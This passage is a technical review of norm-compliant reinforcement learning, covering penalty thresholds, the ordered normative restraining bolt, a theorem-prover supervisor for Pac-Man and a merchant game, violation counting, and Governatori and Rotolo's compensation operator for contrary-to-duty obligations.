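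Errors in the labels have a similar effect. If a silent courier incurs the penalty with probability d, and one that has reported incurs it by mistake with probability f, then p₂ must exceed 1/(d − f). With d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the threshold is 1.25. With d = 0.6 and f = 0.5, it is 10. If d and f are equal, no penalty can make the courier report. Neufeld and colleagues assume in their 2026 paper that the labels are correct, but they warn that an agent with noisy labels would receive some unwarranted penalties and escape some warranted ones.

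Cooter reaches the same kind of formula for accidents. If the community expects people to take a precaution that costs B and lowers the probability of an accident by p, he sets the damages at B/p. For example, if a $100 precaution lowers the probability of a child's death by 0.0001, the damages are $1 million. This is the amount that makes a self-interested person take the precaution, not a price put on the child.

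*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a penalty for unsafe states that works for any task in a given environment. The penalty is the range of the ordinary rewards times the longest expected time until the run ends, divided by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. This measure is 1 if nothing happens by chance and approaches 0 as chance matters more. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and runs last up to two steps, the penalty is 2 when the measure is 1 and 20 when it is 0.1. Because the formula covers the worst case, a particular task may need a much smaller penalty.

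Their agent does not need to know these quantities in advance. During training, it sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far, and raises the penalty as that difference grows. A designer could use this method to choose p₁, but not p₂, because the run ends as soon as the agent enters an unsafe state, leaving no later behaviour whose value the agent could estimate.

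### Penalties that are larger than necessary

A designer who cannot calculate the thresholds might choose enormous penalties. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives some support for this. It proves that in deterministic systems a finite penalty is always enough to make an optimal agent avoid failure wherever it can, and that with a larger penalty the agent still performs as well as it can without failing.

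For the courier, however, "never failing" means never crossing the lawn. When the long route is closed, the best way to avoid crossing is to stand still, and any penalty above 8.10 guarantees that the courier does so. The theorem is correct, but a designer who needs the parcel to arrive should avoid the range of penalties it describes. A reparational duty is useful only if p₁ is low enough for the courier to accept a violation sometimes, or if the courier violates the norm by accident.

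Large penalties can also prevent an agent from learning. Massiani and colleagues note that they may lead to poor exploration, and they expect that in practice the smallest sufficient penalty is best. *NormGym* offers a striking example. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, place a newcomer in a simulated community with an arbitrary hidden norm, such as a rule about which door to use. As one of their baselines, they trained a separate deep Q-network (DQN) for each of 50 norms. The agent earned 10 for each of two goals and lost 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per norm violation. They then trained it again without the penalties for collisions and violations:

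| Simpler of two networks, familiar layout | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Goals reached | 100% | 10.7% |
| Both goals reached without a violation | 6.7% | 8.0% |

The penalties reduced the agent's successes by almost 90% and hardly increased the number of compliant successes. With penalties, the agent waited on 55% of its steps, and in about a fifth of the test runs it only waited.

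This agent loses about 8.7 in discounted reward if it waits through a whole training run, and an agent that complies and reaches its goals quickly does much better, so the penalties did not make waiting the best policy. The agent probably incurred so many penalties while exploring that it learned to keep still before it had discovered how to comply. Some of the norms also depend on what the agent did earlier, such as whether it visited a certain zone before sitting down, and its input contains no automaton state to record this. The experiment does not separate the effect of the norm penalty from that of the collision penalty.

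### Calculating the smallest penalties

Neufeld and colleagues introduced the ordered normative restraining bolt in 2025. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking, so the designer does not have to guess them.

The method treats each norm as a separate objective, alongside the ordinary task reward. For norm i, the reward is −1 whenever the agent violates that norm and 0 otherwise. The agent keeps a Q-table for each objective. To choose an action, it multiplies the entries for each norm i by the penalty rᵢ, adds them to the task entries, and picks the action with the highest total. This leads to the same behaviour as the original bolt, because the penalties enter the total in the same way.

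When each norm has its own objective, a policy is maximally compliant if, in every state, no other policy has a higher value on any of these objectives. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy minimises the expected discounted count of violations of each norm. This follows directly because the value of a norm's objective is exactly minus this count.

Because violations are discounted, a maximally compliant agent might postpone one and end up committing more. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation now counts as 1, while violations ten and eleven steps from now count as 0.35 and 0.31. If the agent had to choose, it would take the two later violations, which total 0.66, over the immediate one.

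A maximally compliant policy exists if every state has an action that is best for all norms at once. The courier meets this condition. The long route is best for both of its norms, and if the courier has already crossed the lawn, it can report without crossing again. If it had to cross the lawn again to report, reporting would involve a new breach, and no action would be best for both norms.

The ranking settles such conflicts. The algorithm looks for the policies that do best on the highest-ranked norm, then for those among them that do best on the second, and so on, with the task last. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists and that an agent follows one if it behaves optimally under the calculated penalties.

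To find the penalties, the algorithm first needs to know what each policy achieves on each objective. The courier's three plans look like this:

| Plan | Discounted crossings | Discounted failures to report | Task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | 0 | 0 | 5.31 |
| Cross and report | 0.9 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Cross in silence | 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.10 |

Convex hull value iteration calculates such rows for every state. Like ordinary value iteration, it works by repeatedly looking one step ahead, but it stores a set of rows for each state instead of a single value. It discards any row that no choice of penalties would make the best. The algorithm then picks the row that fits the ranking, which for the courier is the row for the long route.

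Finally, a linear program (a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints) finds the penalties with the smallest total for which the chosen row beats every other row by a small margin ε. For the courier at the start of its run, it minimises p₁ + p₂ subject to

5.31 ≥ 7.29 − 0.9p₁ + ε

5.31 ≥ 8.10 − 0.9p₁ − 0.81p₂ + ε

and both penalties being greater than zero. The solution is surprising: p₁ is about 3.10 and p₂ is almost zero. This total is lower than the 3.20 for p₁ = 2.20 and p₂ = 1, because p₁ deters crossing slightly more per unit. The courier takes the long route as intended. But if it ever finds itself on the wrong side of the lawn, it has no reason to report.

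The complete linear program prevents this because it requires the chosen policy to be best in every state of the extended MDP. In the state "report due", this means that p₂ must exceed 1. Neufeld and colleagues remark, however, that in practice the constraints for the possible starting states are enough, and for an environment with one starting state they use only those. This shortcut saves a great deal of work, but it is dangerous for reparational duties because an agent that normally complies never reaches the states where they apply. A designer who uses it should at least keep the constraints for the states that follow a breach.

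### The merchant's penalties

The shortcut does no harm in the Travelling Merchant, where the path from home to the market leads through a dangerous area. A breach and the response to it are therefore part of every successful run. Neufeld and colleagues calculated penalties for two sets of norms:

| Norm | With a duty to arrive by sunset | With a duty to unload |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset | 15.5 | – |
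| Stay out of dangerous areas | 57.5 | 2.9 |
| Unload if attacked there | – | 67.7 |

The duty to unload is the contrary-to-duty obligation, and its rank relative to the ban on dangerous areas does not matter, because obeying one never requires the merchant to violate the other. With penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, the merchant responded to both areas as it had with the penalties of 5 and 120 that Neufeld and colleagues picked by hand in 2024. The hand-picked penalties were thus about 1.7 times as large as necessary.

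The ban needs a penalty of 57.5 when the merchant has no duty to unload, but only 2.9 when it does. This is probably because a merchant with the duty loses its goods if it enters the second area, so it has little to gain there, while a merchant without the duty can fight and keep everything. The courier's threshold for crossing falls from 3.10 to 2.20 for the same reason. In the test with the duty, the game also forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so the duty may not explain the whole difference between the merchant's two penalties.

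The size of a penalty does not show how important the norm is, since the sunset norm ranks above the ban but has the smaller penalty. The merchant already earns something by reaching the market, so the sunset penalty only has to be large enough that, together with those earnings, it outweighs the penalty for entering a dangerous area. The courier's delivery deadline p₃ works the same way.

The smallest penalties leave an agent little room for error. At p₂ = 1.01, reporting is better than silence by only 0.008, so a courier whose Q-table is slightly wrong may choose silence. The merchant learned the right path in 5,000 training episodes, but a designer who does not need the exact minimum would be wise to set the penalties somewhat higher.

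The calculation also takes a lot of time and memory. With two norms and a small map, the sunset case took about two and a half hours on one processor core and needed up to 256 GB of memory. The contrary-to-duty case ran on a computer with 16 GB. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 4 actions and 20 states, there are over a trillion policies, and every automaton multiplies the number of states. Value iteration also requires the transition probabilities, which Q-learning doesn't need. A designer who has these probabilities and can complete the calculation could derive the best policy directly from it, so the penalties are most useful for understanding the norms.

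Separate Q-tables also let the designer switch off a norm by setting its penalty to zero. In one test, a permission to extract wood came into force after 15 steps, and the merchant began to use it then. If a norm has a contrary-to-duty obligation, the designer has to switch off both together. Otherwise, when the ban on crossing the lawn lapses for a day, the courier's second automaton still reads "lawn" and requires a report, although there is no violation to report.

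### Strict priority when the agent cannot rule out a breach

Neufeld had earlier avoided the choice of penalties in a different way in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), which makes compliance an objective separate from the task, with punishments that work "regardless of their magnitude". This works if the agent first finds the most compliant actions and considers its task only to choose among them, because doubling all the punishments does not change which actions are most compliant.

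Such a strict priority fails when every useful action carries some risk. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Leaving the garage always carries a small risk of collision. If staying inside carries none, a strict ranking keeps the car parked forever, because no success at lower-ranked objectives can outweigh even a tiny increase in that risk.

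Contrary-to-duty obligations are often attached to norms of this kind. Robohub's article on the ordered bolt describes a car that must keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind comes closer, the car must slow down to leave more room in front. The car cannot control the driver behind it, so it risks violating the 10-metre norm whenever it is on the road. Under a strict ranking it would stay in the garage, and the duty to slow down would never apply.

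Neufeld and colleagues therefore replaced the strict ranking with a score. For each norm, they calculate a compliance rate that is 1 if the agent commits no violations and falls towards 0 as violations increase. They multiply the rate for a norm of rank w by bʷ, sum the results and add the average game score as a fraction of the maximum. With b = 10, losing one percentage point of compliance with a norm is acceptable if it gains more than ten points of compliance with the norm one rank below. A very large b restores the strict ranking.

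The choice of b mattered in Pac-Man. In one norm set, the agent had to eat a ghost before it scored 100 points and was allowed to eat only blue ghosts. A higher b led to slightly fewer violations of the first norm, which ranked higher, but many more violations of the second. Under the strict ranking, this exchange would count as an improvement.

### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

Pac-Man has far too many states for convex hull value iteration, so Neufeld and colleagues searched for good penalties by trial. For each norm set, a search program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. For each combination, they trained five agents, let each play 1,000 games, and calculated the score with b = 10. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core. A full search with training runs of this length takes about 2,500 core-hours, although it needs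 little memory and many machines can share the work.

When the only norm was a ban on eating ghosts, larger penalties at first reduced violations and lowered the game score. Both levelled off beyond a certain penalty size, as Massiani and colleagues' theorem predicts for a norm the agent can obey. The search settled on a penalty of 1,637, although a ghost is worth only 200 points, because nothing in the search favours the smallest sufficient penalty. Neufeld and colleagues also applied the search to the Travelling Merchant, where it found different penalties from the exact algorithm but led to the same policy.

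When Neufeld and colleagues combined the ban with the duty to eat a ghost before 100 points, there was no such safe region, because too large a penalty for eating made Pac-Man miss the deadline more often. The courier's p₁ has an upper limit for the same reason, since a severe penalty for the breach stops the agent from doing what justifies the breach.

The conflict forces a breach in any game that reaches 100 points, so it regularly triggers the contrary-to-duty obligation to stop for a turn. The table sets the results for all three norms beside those of baseline agents, which trained without any norms:

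| Average per game | DQN, no norms | DQN, norms | PPO, no norms | PPO, norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosts eaten | 3.71 | 0.86 | 3.64 | 1.10 |
| Failures to stop afterwards | 3.43 | 0 | 3.39 | 0.0032 |
| Failures to stop, per ghost eaten | 92% | 0% | 93% | 0.3% |
| Failures to eat a ghost in time | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

The baseline agents stopped after eating a ghost only 7 or 8% of the time, presumably by chance. Neufeld and colleagues report that PPO failed on 0.08% of all possible occasions, a lower rate than the one in the table. Their count of occasions appears to include ghosts that the agent could have eaten but did not.

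The table also shows that the agents did not treat stopping as permission to eat more ghosts. A ghost earns 200 points and a lost turn subtracts one, so an agent penalized only for not stopping would have eaten as many ghosts as the baseline and stopped after each. The PPO agents ate 1.10 per game, only slightly more than the one the conflict required. The penalty for eating was therefore large enough to keep the ban effective after the first breach, and small enough that the agents still ate the ghost they had to eat.

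The DQN agents never failed to stop, even though the search had chosen their penalties for PPO. This suggests that the penalty for not stopping does not need careful tuning. But stopping for one turn is about the easiest repair possible, since the agent can do it at once with a single action. The search also tried no penalty below 50, which is 50 times the one point the agent loses by stopping. If Pac-Man instead had to return to its starting position after eating a ghost, it would lose many turns, risk meeting the other ghost on the way, and have to connect a penalty with a choice it made long before. Neufeld and colleagues did not test a repair of this kind.

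The forced breach also gave the agents practice at stopping in most of their training games. A courier that has learned to take the long route gets almost no practice at reporting, because it rarely crosses the lawn. A larger p₂ does not help, because the courier learns the penalty for not reporting only by being in the state "report due". Its designer may have to start some training runs in that state.

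## Supervisors that choose the least bad action

A courier that rarely crosses the lawn gets little practice at reporting a crossing. It would not need that practice if a separate program worked out what the norms require at each step. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) presents such a program for agents that have already learned their task. The supervisor uses a theorem prover to find which available actions comply with a set of norms, and the agent chooses among them. If no action complies, the supervisor lets the agent choose among the least bad ones.

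### Proving what is obligatory

The supervisor's norms are rules in defeasible deontic logic, a logic in which a conclusion can give way to a stronger one. A theory in this logic has four parts:

- facts, which are statements that are true at the moment;
- "counts as" rules, such as "unloading counts as negotiating during an attack";
- rules that create duties under certain conditions;
- priorities, which determine which of two opposed rules wins.

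*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives the example of a driver who is forbidden to speed but required to speed when taking a dying child to hospital. The second rule has priority. To prove a duty, the prover must find a rule for it whose conditions all hold. It must also show that every rule for the opposite duty either has a condition that fails or is overridden by a stronger rule whose conditions hold.

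On an ordinary day, the hospital rule does not apply, so the prover derives that the driver must not speed. In the emergency, both rules apply and the hospital rule takes priority, so the driver must speed and has no duty to keep to the limit. Without a priority, the two rules would block each other and neither duty would follow, whereas standard deontic logic would derive a contradiction. Another kind of rule, the defeater, can block a duty without creating one, and designers use it to express permissions.

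A rule's conditions can include duties as well as facts, which is useful for contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, the designer could add the rule "if you must not speed and you are speeding, report it". In the emergency, the prover cannot prove that the driver must not speed, so the driver has no duty to report. An automaton that reads only the label "speeding" would require a report with or without an emergency, unless its designer also wrote the exception into the reporting norm.

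The logic has an extension with a special operator for compensation, but the supervisor does not use it and treats contrary-to-duty obligations as ordinary rules. Neufeld and colleagues chose the logic partly because the prover's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the theory.

### One decision of the supervisor

The first tests used Pac-Man and the ban on eating ghosts, which Neufeld and colleagues call the "vegan" norm. Pac-Man can eat a ghost only while the ghost is "scared", which lasts for a while after Pac-Man eats a power pellet. Suppose Pac-Man is in cell (2, 3) of the maze and a scared ghost is in cell (2, 4), directly to the north. The supervisor then takes these steps:

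1. It translates the state into facts: Pac-Man is at (2, 3), the ghost is at (2, 4) and the ghost is scared.
2. It adds the rules that matter in this state. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. A ghost at (2, 4) is within reach of a Pac-Man that moves north from (2, 3). If a scared ghost is within reach to the north and Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, it must not move north. Similar rules cover the other actions.
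3. It runs the theorem prover, SPINdle, which proves that Pac-Man must not move north.
4. It removes every forbidden action from the list, and Pac-Man takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

Standing still is forbidden here too. The ghost moves at random and might run into Pac-Man, and the supervisor treats any action that could lead to eating a ghost as a violation. Pac-Man can still move east, south or west if no walls are in the way.

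The supervisor regenerates the rules about positions at each step, so the theory rarely has more than 50 rules, and the prover takes 1.1 milliseconds on average. The norms are separate from what the agent has learned, so a designer can change them without retraining the agent.

### When every action is forbidden

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a normative deadlock in a game of Pac-Man. One scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man, and the other was just around a corner to the north-west. Pac-Man could go east, go west or stand still, and any of these might have led it to eat a ghost.

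In a deadlock, the supervisor scores each action. It assumes the action is obligatory, runs the prover again, and reads from the prover's log which rules applied and which were defeated. Rules against the action are defeated because they conflict with the assumption. The score is the number of rules that applied minus the number defeated, and the supervisor keeps the actions with the highest score. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between the commands of the Vedas. His principle is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

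They then added a contrary-to-duty obligation modelled on Forrester's gentle murder: if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. Moving east or west then conflicted with two norms and standing still with only one, so the supervisor recommended standing still. They demonstrated this on the one recorded situation and did not measure how the rule affects whole games.

The pacifist Merchant is a fuller test. Neufeld and colleagues found that the supervisor produces the right path in this case, where both temporal formulas had failed. The supervisor first looks for actions that comply, and the detour around the second area complies. It compares violations only when no action complies. When the Merchant is attacked, it chooses unloading because that breaks fewer norms than fighting.

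However, an action can score higher simply because more rules apply to it. Suppose two actions each break one norm, but only the first triggers a contrary-to-duty obligation, which it fulfils at once. Fulfilling this obligation adds a point, so the supervisor prefers the first action, even though the second may be no worse. Counting only violations avoids this problem.

### Results in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues tested two trained agents for 1,000 games each, with and without the supervisor. The "hungry" agent had learned to hunt scared ghosts. The "safe" agent could not tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and had learned to avoid them all.

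| Agent | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | no | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Hungry | yes | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Safe | no | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
| Safe | yes | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |

The supervisor prevented about 98% of the hungry agent's violations and hardly affected how often the agent won. Most of the drop in the agent's score came from the ghosts it no longer ate, which were worth about 340 points per game. In the first test, in 2021, the supervised hungry agent ate no ghosts in 100 games, so the remaining violations are rare enough for a short test to miss.

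The supervisor recorded every state in which it found no compliant action, and these records showed that the violations occurred in such deadlocks. In almost all the deadlocks, Pac-Man was in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on each side. Once in 2,000 games, a single ghost trapped it in a dead end. Neufeld and colleagues argue that no other deadlocks are possible, because two ghosts cannot block three exits.

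Pac-Man also ate a ghost in a way that the supervisor did not count as a violation. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter the cell with a power pellet at the same moment, the ghost becomes scared only as they meet, and Pac-Man eats it. The ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks the move, so no rule forbids it.

Since the records show where deadlocks happen, a designer can add norms that keep the agent away from those places. Neufeld and colleagues tried this with a "vegetarian" Pac-Man that is allowed to eat orange ghosts but not blue ones. It ate one blue ghost in 100 games without the extra norm and none with it. But in the longer tests it ate no blue ghosts with or without the norm, so these results are little evidence of how much the norm helps.

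### A record of earlier breaches

The supervisor's facts normally describe only the present. Neufeld and colleagues added persistent facts, which stay in the theory for the rest of the game, so that norms can refer to an earlier breach. For example, when Pac-Man eats a blue ghost, the supervisor adds the fact "violated the norm with a blue ghost". A designer could use such a fact to trigger a duty to report or apologise, and remove the fact once the agent has done so.

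Neufeld and colleagues used it to trigger permissions instead. In one version, Pac-Man could eat any ghost after its first violation. Pac-Man committed 55 violations in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. In a second version, it could eat only another ghost of the same colour, and it committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts.

They considered these violation counts significantly higher than the 43 under the plain ban in the same number of games, but differences of 12 and 14 between such small counts could easily be due to chance. They explain the increase by the agent earning more reward once a violation had unlocked the permission, and so learning to get into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. If the effect is real, it would be an important warning about rules that relax after a breach.

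### Judging one step at a time

The supervisor considers only the next action, and the agent it controls learned its task without any norms. The agent can therefore reach a deadlock that it would have avoided by taking the norms into account when planning. Neufeld illustrates this with a self-driving car whose route leads along a one-way street to a private road that it may not enter. Every step along the street is legal, but at the end the car must either enter the private road or reverse illegally.

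An agent can also get stuck without violating anything. Neufeld and colleagues forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets, which it does not need to win. It ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games. The agent had learned to head for those cells, and when the supervisor blocked its preferred move, the next best was sometimes to stand still, so it waited in front of the pellet until the situation changed or a ghost caught it. Ghosts could also trap it in more places, because it would not cross a pellet's cell even to escape.

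The effect matters for contrary-to-duty obligations because these apply only after a violation. The supervisor can choose the mildest response once a violation is unavoidable, but it does not make such situations rarer. A designer who sees the agent reliably obey these obligations might overlook that they should rarely have applied.

### Training with the supervisor's verdicts

In 2022, Neufeld addressed this problem by using the supervisor during training, in a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning. The agent learns a second Q-table for compliance, with a reward of −1 when the supervisor classifies its action as a violation and 0 otherwise. It chooses the action with the highest compliance value and uses the task values only to break ties. Because the compliance table also estimates future violations, the car can learn to avoid the one-way street.

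*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* reports a test of this method on a small Pac-Man maze of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

| Training | Supervisor in the test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
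| Task and norms | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task and norms | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

In this maze, the supervisor alone reduced the average score from 442 to 25. Training the agent with the supervisor's verdicts restored the score, but the agent still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Combining the two gave the best results on every measure except ghosts eaten, because the agent ate one in the accident with the power pellet. Training helps the agent avoid trouble, while the supervisor catches the remaining mistakes.

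In a larger maze, the agent that put compliance strictly first stayed in its starting position, where it could not violate anything. A version that used a weighted sum of the two values played well. It ate 0.034 ghosts per game without the supervisor and 0.021 with it.

In that maze, the agent's inputs also limited what it could learn from verdicts. When Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts, the agent still avoided all ghosts, because its inputs included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colour. With separate inputs for the two colours, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game and 0.02 orange ones. An agent trained only on its task benefited from the permission without new inputs, because the supervisor checked the ghosts' colours. An agent that has to learn a repair, however, needs the persistent fact about the breach among its inputs.

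### Why a yes-or-no verdict is not enough

Norm-guided learning lost the supervisor's ability to choose the least bad action. Suppose an agent has two norms, "do a" and "if you do not do a, do b", and only the actions b and c are available. It cannot avoid violating the first norm, but it can obey the second by choosing b. The penalty is −1 whether the agent violates one norm or both, so it is the same for b and c, and the agent takes whichever is better for its task.

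The merchant has the same problem during an attack. It is already in a dangerous area, so unloading and fighting both count as violations. When Neufeld trained it with yes-or-no verdicts, it avoided the second area but fought in the first, because that let it keep its goods.

The early supervisor's definition of a violation caused part of the trouble. It counted an action as a violation if the prover could show that the action was forbidden. The agent can do only one thing at a time, so a duty to do *a* forbids everything else, including *b*. This prohibition overrides the duty to do *b*, so the contrary-to-duty obligation has no effect.

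In 2024 Neufeld adopted a different definition. The supervisor adds the chosen action to the facts and lists every duty that the prover can prove but whose fulfilment it cannot prove. Each such duty is one violation:

| Action | "Do a" | "If not a, do b" | Yes-or-no penalty | Number of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | violated | fulfilled | 1 | 1 |
| c | violated | violated | 1 | 2 |

The new definition also handles duties that an agent can fulfil in several ways. Suppose singing counted as negotiating, just as unloading does. The old supervisor would have had to turn the duty to negotiate into duties to unload and to sing, which exclude each other because the merchant can do only one thing at a time. Under the new definition, either action proves that the merchant has negotiated, so neither violates the duty.

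### Violation counting

Neufeld's method, violation counting, uses these numbers to choose between actions that the compliance table rates equally. The agent chooses in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the highest long-run compliance value.
2. Among these, keep the ones that violate the fewest norms now.
3. Among these, take the one that is best for the task, and choose at random if several are equally good.

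For the attacked merchant, unloading and fighting have the same long-run value. Unloading violates one norm and fighting violates two, so the second step removes fighting. The trained merchant took the path that the pacifist norms require.

The long-run value comes first because the agent may need to accept a violation now to prevent several later. Neufeld tested this on a map with four dangerous areas. After the first area, the merchant could either enter the second and then travel safely, or go around it and have to pass through the other two. It entered the second area and handed over its goods there. A supervisor that considers only the next action would have made it take the detour, which is legal at that moment but leads to one more violation overall.

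This result deserves some weight because the method combines two abilities that earlier versions had only separately: planning around future violations and obeying a contrary-to-duty obligation when a violation occurs. However, the evidence comes from one small, deterministic game, which allowed the merchant to move only towards the market. If the merchant could have waited safely at home, a method that puts compliance first would have kept it there. Neufeld names this as a problem for future work.

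### Calculating the verdicts in advance

Running a theorem prover at every step of training is slow and often wasteful, because many states have the same relevant labels. Neufeld therefore calculates a normative filter before training begins. The prover runs once for each action under each combination of the labels that appear in the norms, and the filter stores the number of violations. During training, the agent looks up the stored number.

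The pacifist norms mention just two labels, "at_danger" and "attacked", so the filter covers four combinations. Neufeld built it in 484 milliseconds and compared the training times:

| Training episodes | Prover at every step | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 732.62 | 3.34 |
| 1,000 | 1,508.54 | 6.87 |
| 3,000 | 4,541.65 | 20.85 |

The filter reduces training time by about 99.5%. Neufeld gives these times in milliseconds, but seconds are more plausible, because 3.34 milliseconds for 500 episodes would mean that each journey across the map took less than 7 microseconds.

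The saving shrinks as the norms become more complicated, because each additional label doubles the number of combinations. With 20 more labels, a filter that now takes 484 milliseconds would take almost six days, assuming each run of the prover took the same time as before. A designer can leave out combinations that never occur, but has to know which ones they are.

A filter stores only numbers, so it cannot show why an action is a violation. Neufeld suggests restarting the supervisor whenever the agent chooses an action that violates at least one norm, so that it can write a report listing the state, the norms and the number of violations for each alternative. Where the norms require someone to report a breach, this report could fulfil that duty without the agent having to learn it.

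### What a count leaves out

Counting treats all violations as equally serious. Suppose a delivery robot's brakes fail, and it can either hit a pedestrian or swerve across a lawn and through a flower bed. If there are separate norms against hitting people, crossing lawns and damaging flowers, hitting the pedestrian counts as one violation and swerving counts as two, so the robot hits the pedestrian.

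The logic's priorities do not prevent this because they apply only to conflicts between rules with opposite conclusions, such as "speed" and "do not speed". No rule in this example requires what another forbids, and the norms conflict only because of the robot's situation. Neufeld acknowledges this limitation and suggests giving violations different weights.

The count also depends on how the designer divides up the norms. If a single norm against damaging gardens replaced the separate ones for lawns and flowers, each option would count as one violation. Hitting ten people counts the same as hitting one, unless there is a separate norm for each person.

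A less obvious problem comes from the long-run value, which counts the steps with a violation and ignores how many norms each step violates. Suppose a courier is in the middle of a wide lawn. It must not be on the lawn, and if it is, it must rake over its tracks as it goes. It needs three steps to leave if it rakes and two if it runs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two ways out compare as follows:

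| Way out | Steps on the lawn | Violations at each step | Discounted steps with a violation | Discounted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk and rake | 3 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Run | 2 | 2 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.90 | 2 · 1.90 = 3.80 |

Raking leads to fewer violations in total, but running ends the breach sooner. The agent's first step therefore rules out raking, and the number of norms violated never affects the decision. The agent will choose any faster exit over a repair that prolongs the breach, however many other norms that exit violates. The Merchant example could not show this, because unloading and fighting both end the attack in one step.

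The count also plays no part in planning. Suppose the merchant must pass through one of two dangerous areas, equally far away and equally long. In the left one it can hand over its goods, but in the right one the bandits force it to fight. When it chooses between them it is not yet violating anything, and both routes lead to the same number of steps with a violation. It therefore chooses the route that is better for its task. That is the right one, where it can keep its goods but violates two norms instead of one.

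The choice rule is also difficult to apply in practice because its second step compares only actions whose long-run values are exactly equal. In a world with chance events, the agent's estimates for two equally good actions will usually differ slightly, so the agent will choose based on that difference without comparing the counts. A designer would have to set a tolerance within which values are treated as equal.

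Giving the agent −1 for every norm it violates at a step, instead of −1 for the step as a whole, would solve the problems of raking and of the two areas. The courier would then rake, because the total penalty would be 2.71 with raking and 3.80 without it, and the merchant would go left. Weighting the penalties could also let the method account for how serious each violation is. Raking would remain the better option as long as the penalty for not raking is more than 0.43 times the penalty for being on the lawn.

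This resembles the separate penalties of the normative restraining bolt, which Neufeld and colleagues also introduced in 2024. However, norm-guided learning keeps the norms apart from the task, so only the ratios between the penalties matter, and a designer doesn't have to compare them with the value of a delivery. But this separation makes the method harder to use with neural networks. Neufeld and colleagues chose a single combined reward for their 2026 Pac-Man agents because they knew of no standard deep-learning library that supports several objectives.

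The supervisor also cannot reason about time, and Neufeld notes that it cannot handle duties with deadlines. A persistent fact can record that the courier owes a report, but no rule in the logic can express "before nightfall". The designer could use an automaton to track the deadline and give its current state to the supervisor as a fact. The supervisor could then treat "the report is overdue" like any other condition.

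## Ordered chains of duties and planning a return to compliance

The normative supervisor treats "if you cross the lawn, report it" as an ordinary rule, and the designer has to connect it by hand to the ban on crossing. *Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) introduced an operator, ⊗, that joins a duty and its repairs into a single norm. The chain b₁ ⊗ b₂ ⊗ b₃ means that b₁ is obligatory, that b₂ becomes obligatory if the agent violates b₁, and that b₃ becomes obligatory if it violates b₂ as well.

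### The compensation operator

A chain with a condition c is written c ⇒ b₁ ⊗ b₂ ⊗ … ⊗ bₙ. Under its detachment rule, which determines when each duty comes into force, bₖ is obligatory if c is true and the agent has violated every earlier duty in the chain. The first duty, b₁, is therefore obligatory if c is true.

Suppose the courier must stay off the lawn, must report if it crosses, and must pay for new grass if it doesn't report. The chain is "stay off ⊗ report ⊗ pay", with no condition:

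| What the courier does | Duties in force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| stays off | stay off | fully compliant |
| crosses and reports | stay off, report | weakly compliant |
| crosses, does not report, pays | stay off, report, pay | weakly compliant |
| crosses and does neither | stay off, report, pay | violating |

Governatori and Rotolo call these statuses ideal, sub-ideal and non-ideal. Nothing compensates for violating the last duty in a chain. The chain orders duties by preference and includes no times, so a deadline for the report has to be specified separately.

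Legislators rarely write chains, so the 2006 logic builds them from separate norms. The norms c ⇒ b₁ and d ∧ ¬b₁ ⇒ b₂ together yield c ∧ d ⇒ b₁ ⊗ b₂. The logic then discards any norm that the new chain covers.

The separate norms O(¬cross|⊤), O(report|cross) and O(pay|cross ∧ ¬report) would put the same duties in force in every row of the table, but they differ from the chain in two ways. First, a courier that crosses and reports has made up for the violation under the chain, but has still violated one of the separate norms. Second, the chain imposes the next duty only after a violation. If an emergency rule overrides the ban, a courier that crosses has no duty to report under the chain, but O(report|cross) would still require a report.

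The first difference is a drawback when a repair is meant only to limit the damage. Forrester's two norms merge into "do not kill ⊗ kill gently", which gives a gentle murderer the same status as a company that destroys illegally collected data. In the later defeasible deontic logic of Governatori and colleagues, whoever writes a rule also writes its chain, and so can reserve ⊗ for duties that compensate for a violation.

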